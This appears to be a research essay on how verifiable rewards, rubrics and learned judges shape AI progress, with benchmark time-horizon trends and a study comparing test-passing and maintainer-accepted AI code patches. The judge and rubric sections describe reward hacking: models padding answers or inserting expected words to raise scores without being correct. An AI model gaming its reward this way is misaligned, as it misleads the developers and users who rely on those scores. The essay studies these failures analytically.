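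Imitation could improve mathematics scores almost as much as reinforcement learning, but it weakened other skills. The copy that imitated long solutions averaged 49.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, while its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, compared with 70.0 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. An audit of more than 20 open models found a similar difference between the two methods. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and so changes the model less. Huan and colleagues confirmed this smaller change by measuring the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gave to different words.

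These results support Karpathy's view that imitation is the weaker method. They provide less evidence about hard-to-check work, because even the tests that Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning" use automatic scoring. These include questions about a passage of text and a test of common sense about time. The score on instruction following, perhaps the test closest to everyday assistance, rose by less than a point.

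Training can carry over between checkable tasks even when the training tasks do not resemble the test. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write small programs that each generate logic puzzles and check the solutions. They kept 418 programs after filtering and used them to make 16,000 puzzles. Training on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school-level word problems from 82.3% to 91.4%, and on the 2024 AIME competition from 9.8% to 14.0%, although the puzzles were not designed to teach mathematics.

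Two further comparisons help explain the gain. With the number of puzzles held constant, a greater variety of programs led to better results. Verifiers written in code also worked better than solutions written by a model. On a broad reasoning benchmark, the relative improvement was 14% with verifiers and 4% without them. The verifier comparison is more direct evidence for the value of checking than a comparison between fields, though it again comes from a Qwen model.

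But carry-over can fail even between very similar tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a program's code and find two different inputs that would produce a given output. Each program turned one string of digits into another, and a verifier could check the answers by running it. After training, the model scored about 90% on unseen programs, and in 85% of cases it worked backwards through the code, as a person might.

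The researchers then made the problems harder. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems asked for three to six inputs instead of two, but fell to 6% on programs whose inputs and outputs had different lengths. On the three hardest sets of problems, the model worked backwards, as it had learned to do, less than half of the time. Otherwise it tried combinations of digits, often until it reached its answer-length limit.

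Adding an equal number of problems with exactly one solution largely restored the method, nearly doubling how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems and greatly improving its accuracy. The added problems were not clearly harder than the original ones and looked less like the test, so their benefit was hard to predict. This result and those on puzzle variety suggest that carry-over depends heavily on the mixture of training tasks. Pang and Wang designed their problems to expose such a failure, and frontier developers train on far more varied tasks. Still, their experiment shows that a high score on new but similar problems is weak evidence of carry-over to different ones.

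### Whether RLVR adds ability

A more basic dispute is whether RLVR teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. In the second case, what the model learned before RLVR would limit the gains, including any that carry over to hard-to-check work.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, then:

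probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves every problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures, so it is far more useful on a single attempt but solves fewer of the problems given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

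Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems. At least one successful attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six problems from the AIME competition. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model that learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did better than the base model at every number of attempts.

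Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts. If its true success rate is one in eight, it is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But that training can make the model's attempts more alike, which may stop it from solving other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

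During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The gains do not prove that it learned something new, because training may have made a very rare success more common. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

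Their stronger evidence comes from changing the training. In one version, the model learned only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such a group, but Chen and colleagues gave every failed attempt a score of −1, which shifted probability from those attempts to others. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A more refined method had a modest effect at 256 attempts. It solved three more of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition than the base model did, and its scores on the other three benchmarks differed from the base model's by less than half a point.

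Another argument is that new skills can come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which a model practises simple sub-tasks it can already solve and then builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), other experiments suggest that RLVR can teach models to combine skills from earlier training, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since much of what people call a new ability is a new combination of familiar steps.

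The evidence supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. In small models, standard training mostly improves reliability, and the model can lose some rare solutions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change this, and they name better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as possible improvements. Their results therefore do not establish a limit for frontier models.

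Greater reliability alone may also lengthen time horizons considerably. Suppose a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed. At 99% reliability per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. Real tasks are less simple because models can notice and correct their errors, but the example shows how a model could complete much longer tasks without learning any new kind of step.

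Reliability matters even more when work is hard to check, because somebody has to read the attempts to find a good one. A user with a verifier can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so a rare success is valuable. If the reliability gained from RLVR carries over, it could help most with the work that RLVR cannot train directly.

### Comparing answers with an expert's

Researchers have also tried to reward hard-to-check work directly. The smallest change from an ordinary verifier is to keep the answer key but let a model decide whether an answer matches it, which helps when correct answers can take many forms. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its exam data had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could check. Among university questions from many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

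Su and colleagues took exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law, economics and psychology, removed the multiple-choice options and kept the experts' answers. During training, a judge model took the question, the last step of the response and the expert's answer as input, and classified the two answers as matching or not. The reward was either this yes-or-no label or the probability the judge assigned to it. To reduce the compute needed for judging, they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 labels from a model ten times as large.

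Training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with the small judge's graded rewards raised its accuracy on the university questions from 15.0% to 31.2%. Training it with a simple rule that looked for the expert's answer within the response raised accuracy to only 24.2%. In a separate experiment, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge, but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

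One possible explanation is that models trained with the rule learned to include the expected words without giving a correct answer. Su and colleagues do not test this, but it would resemble the failure of the verifier that rewarded the word "python". The judge may also have faults. The model that scored the final results also made the decisions used to train the small judge, so responses that exploited errors the two shared would have counted as correct. The scoring model agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of responses, which makes a large error less likely. But two judges can agree on ordinary answers and still disagree on answers from a model trained to score well with one of them.

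This method makes more work checkable, but only where an expert can write a correct answer in advance. An expert can do this for an exam question about contract law but not for a legal brief, because many different arguments could succeed.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric reward can be used for questions without a single correct answer. A judge model scores each response against a list of criteria written for that question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. A language model used a reference answer to each question to write a rubric, usually of seven or eight items, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

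In the simplest version, the judge checks each item separately and the reward is a weighted average:

reward = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all the weights

Essential rubric items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric for this question has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3.

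Suppose one response applies the formula and recommends the safe dose without further explanation. It meets both essential items and avoids the pitfall, so its reward is 2.9 / 5.3, or 0.55. Another applies the formula, shows its working and discusses the patient's test results, but recommends the full dose at once. If the judge accepts the working, the response's reward is 2.4 / 5.3, or 0.45. The safe answer scores higher, but by less than a doctor would want, because adding up separate criteria can understate how badly one error spoils an answer.

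Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. After training, they tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the judge in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and 32.0% when the judge used a rubric written without a reference answer. With a rubric based on the reference answer, the model scored 35.9%, about the same as with one written by people (34.8%).

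A rubric is therefore useful by itself, but it works better when it draws on an expert's knowledge. Rubrics written for individual questions also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise and correct. This limits how much human effort rubrics can save, because someone still has to supply good answers or criteria for each new kind of work.

The medical results share a weakness with those of Su and colleagues, because the model that gave the rewards in training, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the final test. A model that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have appeared to give better medical advice. The science results provide a partial check because they come from multiple-choice questions with known answers. Rubric training brought a relative improvement of up to 7% over training with a judge's direct scores in science,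 compared with up to 31% in medicine. The smaller gain on the more objective test could mean that some of the medical gain was superficial, or that rubrics help more with open-ended answers.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a later experiment that used verifiers for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Because rubrics can also improve training on checkable work, it is harder to attribute progress in mathematics to simple verifiers alone.

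### Learned judges and the models that exploit them

Reward models need neither a reference answer nor a rubric. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical survey, explains, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to every score would not change it. The reward model can therefore learn which of two legal briefs people prefer without learning whether either is good enough to file.

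Its scores are also least trustworthy on responses unlike those people compared, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such responses. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes earlier research in which the reward model's score kept rising during training while the true quality of the responses fell. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models often learn to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A model in training can then raise its score by writing longer answers with more headings.

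The usual defence is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. This keeps its responses closer to the kind the reward model can score accurately, but it also limits how much the model can learn. The penalty is not always necessary. Yin and colleagues trained without one, and the chat-trained copy still did best under two judges not used in its training. Its responses had become longer, but it still led on Arena-Hard after adjustment for length and formatting, scoring 77.0 against 62.8 for the mathematics-trained copy. However, their runs lasted only 60 rounds of updates, and longer training would give a model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's faults.

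A judge can be more reliable if it has to justify its decisions. Ball describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker like Lean cannot check. A model trained as a judge assessed each proof against explicit criteria and had to identify specific errors. A further check tested whether those errors were real. The system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

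This is the strongest result here for training without an automatic verifier, and it comes from proofs, which take experts real effort to check. But proofs are an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid and can point to the line where it fails. This gives a judge consistent examples to learn from. Experts agree much less about research directions, so a judge of those would learn from less reliable examples.

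## Growth rates on benchmarks in different fields

The experiments on carry-over compared small models at a single moment in their development. Benchmark scores for the best models cover several years, so researchers can use them to estimate how fast horizons grow in different fields. If easy checking drives progress, horizons should double faster in fields where work is easier to check.

### METR's comparison of fields

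In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for several kinds of work, almost entirely from results that others had published. METR chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. METR compared these with its own software tasks and with driving records for Tesla cars.

The method uses the curve from METR's earlier work, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When a benchmark reported results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

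On OSWorld, for example, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded 72% of the time. METR divides human times by the success rate to allow for failed attempts, which gives about 155 seconds. The research organisation Epoch AI put the best system's score in 2025 at 42.5%. The odds of success were therefore 0.74, whose natural logarithm is −0.30, and dividing that by 0.6 gives −0.50. If every task had the same length, the horizon would be half a doubling shorter than 155 seconds, or about 110 seconds.

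| Kind of work | Data | Source of the human times | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Mostly timed attempts by professionals | About 100 minutes, doubling about every 4 months |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | One researcher's usual times for easy, medium and hard problems | 50 to over 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH and mock AIME papers | The same researcher's attempts and estimates | Same range, with a doubling time of about 3 months on mock AIME |
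| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' notes on each question | Same range |
| Computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | Demonstrations and recorded attempts | 40 to 100 times shorter, doubling at a similar rate |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Distance at assumed speeds | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

METR's own tasks fall in the middle of the range for software, mathematics and science, so the software trend was not specific to one test. Time horizons for computer use appeared to be shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold difference in horizon is about 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the delay. Growth did not appear to be slowing in any field.

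Individual figures are much less certain than the overall pattern. For the MATH benchmark, the human times come from a single researcher who attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. The assumed slope of 0.6 can also distort growth rates. The real slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper, so a rise in the score represents a smaller rise in the horizon than the short method estimates. The short method worked better on METR's own tasks, where its horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's.

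A horizon means little for work in which longer tasks are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, these scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip through the rest. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. It also warned against using the price of freelance programming jobs to measure their difficulty, since one model did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs.

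### Results since 2025

Models have since reached the top of many of these scales. On SWE-bench Verified, gentic.news, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for the newer Claude Fable 5. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR needed harder tasks to measure the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

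When scores level off near the top of a benchmark, the models may still be improving. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. All six had faults, such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, so a model that solved every problem correctly would still have lost points. These faults accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined.

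AI agents have become much better at using computers. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a corrected version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026. Both scores are well above the 72% that people scored on the original OSWorld. Progress was still slower than Epoch AI had predicted. It expected a score above 85% by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scored 83.5%.

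These tasks take people about two minutes, so they don't test whether a model can handle longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system must submit an expense claim by following a written guide and matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points when partial progress counted, but completed 20.6% of the tasks.

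METR's short method gives similar horizons for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two benchmarks. If every task had its benchmark's typical length, the score of 83.5% on the two-minute tasks would imply a horizon of about 17 minutes, and the score of 20.6% on the longer tasks would imply about 20 minutes. The agreement may be partly luck, because both calculations assume a slope of 0.6 and the longer tasks were designed to include situations that are difficult for models.

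The horizon for computer use grew from 110 seconds to between 17 and 20 minutes in roughly a year. That is a little over three doublings, or one about every four months, which is close to the rate for software. The gap between the two fields also seems to have changed little. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, around 40 times as long as the newer model's horizon for computer use. These results fit well with horizons that differ in length but grow at the same rate, though each figure is uncertain by at least a factor of two, so a modest difference in growth rates remains possible.

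Later scores are higher but harder to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks results for AI agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The same calculation would give a horizon of about 65 minutes. However, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for this test, so part of the improvement may come from those changes.

### Why computer use started so far behind

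A program can check most computer-use tasks by inspecting the files, messages and account records that a system leaves behind. Model-based grading contributes only 11.5% of the score on *OSWorld 2.0*. Difficulty of verification therefore doesn't explain the short time horizons in computer use.

In 2025, METR suggested that poor tools were partly to blame. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, often after the model had planned the right action. Models have since become better at finding the right item on a screen. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, reports that the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of this skill, rose from 76.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

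Inaccurate clicking cannot be the only cause of short horizons, because models also had them on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure. Most failures on *OSWorld 2.0* involve losing track of the task. Models forget instructions, miss new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. They use less than 7% of their actions to notice and fix their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but neither completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

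The expense and length of attempts may also have slowed training. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at public prices, so a group of eight attempts would cost about $580. A developer pays less to run its own model, but the attempts still take time. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, according to MindStudio, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. Someone must also build each practice environment. For this benchmark, the researchers built 31 working imitations of services such as banks and email providers, and two people completed every task to test it.

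The final check is only a small part of these costs, so computer use meets Karpathy's condition that a program can score the result but does poorly on his condition that many attempts are affordable. This could explain why AI performs worse on computer use than on code, if developers began large-scale training on computer use later. It would make AI improve more slowly on computer use only if the extra cost kept slowing progress, and the scores so far show little sign of that.

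### Whether progress has accelerated

Another way to test the claim is to compare growth before and after developers adopted RLVR. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change in growth rate in four measures of progress since about 2023: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code under tight limits.

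The mathematics index had to combine tests of very different difficulty. Epoch AI used a standard model from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as the one used to estimate time horizons, but this method estimates difficulty from which systems answer a question correctly, so it does not need data on how long humans take.

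Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve ranked first, although it describes this check as approximate.

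Progress accelerated on every measure except WeirdML V2. On the other three, two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first well-known one in 2024. They brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. For time horizons, doubling the slope of the line halves the doubling time. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the results establish that progress accelerated but not its precise growth rate.

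The timing fits the verification explanation, because RLVR became much more common as reasoning models appeared. But developers also began to use more computing power for each answer in the same few months, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two changes with the available data. Epoch AI adds that the measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated as much. Researchers would need to know whether it did before they could attribute the acceleration to verification.

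The result for WeirdML V2 complicates the explanation, because a program can score that test too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. If so, the faster progress did not fully carry over even to another checkable programming task. But the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not show up in it.

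### The case of mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest support for the claim. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

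The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

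There was no known proof for a model to imitate, so this success is hard to explain as recall of published work. Finding a long proof requires judging which approaches are promising as well as getting each step right, and no verifier scores those judgements as they are made. Rewarding finished proofs can still improve this judgement indirectly, since good choices lead to more successes. In mathematics at least, training on checkable results has probably strengthened a kind of judgement that is hard to check directly.

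Famous successes can mislead because nobody outside the companies sees how many attempts failed. A fixed set of problems avoids this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while Claude's first version took 11 days.

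Mathematics has other advantages, however. It needs no laboratory, and AI companies have put great effort into famous problems because solving them attracts attention. The results show how far AI can go when checking is easy and effort is high, but not how much the proof checker sped up progress.

Mathematicians also disagree with the companies about what counts as progress. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not whether it contains an idea that mathematicians will use elsewhere, which may take them years to find out. On this view, some mathematical work is hard to check, and the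 growth in benchmark scores measures progress only on the work that is easy to check.

### Checkable work on which AI is slow or weak

Driving had by far the slowest growth in METR's study. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human driver taking over) as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, on average k minutes apart, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

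Slow progress on driving is compatible with the verification explanation because, although driver takeovers are easy to record, real traffic meets few of the other conditions for this kind of training. A car cannot face the same situation eight times, a serious mistake can kill someone, and a simulator is useful only if it is realistic. The decision to take over is also a judgement about danger, which may be wrong. Tesla's system is not a language model either, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how far language models' skills carry over.

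The driving figures are uncertain because they come partly from drivers' own reports, and because people may use the system mostly where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for a comparison.

Tasks that are equally easy to check can differ greatly in difficulty. A computer can determine the winner of a game of chess or Go almost instantly, yet chess programs surpassed the best human players in 1997 and Go programs did so only in 2016. METR attributes the delay to the much larger number of possible positions in Go.

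*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and four closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

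The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it, so the results overstate how often models fail on ordinary images. Other tests still found much larger weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. For more than half of the counting questions, no model gave the right answer.

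Few of these failures seem to come from poor logic. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 visual failures by 24 models. In 53% of cases the model misjudged something visible in the image, and in 41% it failed to infer something the image did not show. Only 5% were errors in reasoning from correct observations.

A program can instantly check a model's count of the loops in a picture, and the model can attempt the same picture any number of times, so the task's difficulty must have another cause. Models may succeed too rarely to learn from rewards. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of problem in the exam for active observers, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Models may also lose detail when they convert an image into a form they can process, or developers may have had little reason to train on tangled loops.

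If neglect is the main cause, targeted training should bring rapid progress. The jump on ScreenSpot-Pro somewhat supports this, since finding items on a screen is a visual skill with obvious commercial value. But most of these perception results come from a single date, so they can show that models are weak at some checkable work but can't show whether they are improving slowly.

### Why benchmarks reveal little about hard-to-check work

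METR's study contains almost no hard-to-check work, so differences in ease of checking can explain only a little of the variation in its doubling times. These range from about 3 months for contest mathematics to 20 months for driving. The similar growth rates for software, mathematics and science show that the software trend extends to other checkable work. They provide no evidence that it extends to management or nursing, which METR names as common, highly paid occupations whose main skills the benchmarks hardly cover.

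This gap in the evidence is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs a score. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Its rules required contributors to supply a unique, well-defined answer, such as a number or a formula, and excluded questions that ask for a proof. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues left out image generation so they could grade the answers objectively.

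Efforts to make benchmarks more realistic face the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* aimed for tasks that resemble professional work and let a model grade some details, such as whether an email suited its context. But if a task had too many acceptable results to grade reliably, the instructions were made more specific or the task was removed. Professionals often have to decide for themselves what a good result would be, and a task with stricter instructions no longer tests that skill.

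The choice of fields may add a second bias. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark on which every model will score zero for years, so they tend to choose work where they expect progress soon. METR notes that this would make growth look faster than it is across all work. The bias could also affect fields where answers are easy to check, but it is probably strongest where scoring is expensive, because a team that pays experts to grade every answer wants to see differences between models.

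Even within a field, METR expects automatically scored benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real ones, but its data cannot show whether AI only performs worse on real tasks or also improves more slowly on them. Adding more fields would not settle the question if the new benchmarks were also scored automatically. A better comparison would use the same tasks and change only how people judge success, so that differences in subject, training data and commercial value would not affect the result.

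## The same software work scored by tests and by people

METR has scored the same patches to open-source software both with tests and with human reviewers. Programmers called maintainers decide which patches to merge into a project's official code.

### A small comparison in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the developers had written for them. It passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

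METR staff then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None was good enough, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
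| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in core functionality, the faults were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. One issue asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version worked just like the developer's, but it was longer, made unnecessary checks and did not use a function the project already had. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the agent's version. The average for solutions that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had needed to do the whole job.

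Four solutions are too few to estimate how often passing code is mergeable. If the true share were one half, all four would still be unmergeable about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects, which have unusually high standards. A program can find some of the faults, such as formatting errors, in seconds. The difference between the two scores therefore shows what these tests left out, including some things that don't require human judgment.

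### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five AI models released from mid-2024 to late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

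The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or changed standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates still averaged 24 percentage points below test-pass rates, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

Hiding the source of a patch matters because reviewers may hold AI to a higher standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about human and AI patches that had passed a project's automatic checks. For patches that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. This bias had less chance to affect METR's maintainers, although they might have recognised some AI patches by their style.

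Many rejections concerned code quality, but maintainers also found patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. In those cases the tests had missed the kind of errors they were meant to catch. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so other valid solutions may fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Of the 27 issues that maintainers checked for it, only one had a patch that they approved even though it had failed the tests.

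METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models because every passing solution in the 2025 study had that fault. But the models were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions to the models would remove many of the faults, and it does not present the result as a limit on what they can do.

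Merge rates can be much higher in ordinary use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 patches that agents submitted to GitHub projects, and the share merged ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. People choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask it for revisions, so these figures do not contradict METR's.

A merged patch may still have faults. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent patches and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. Human review is stricter than a test suite but is also an imperfect measure of quality.

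### From merge rates to horizons

The logistic model can convert the difference between the two rates into a level gap. METR's average differences, 34.9 points before the adjustment for human patches and 24.2 points after it, imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests. They also imply that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all patches, or 33% after the adjustment. For tasks of similar length:

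gap in doublings = (ln(odds of passing) − ln(odds of merging)) / β

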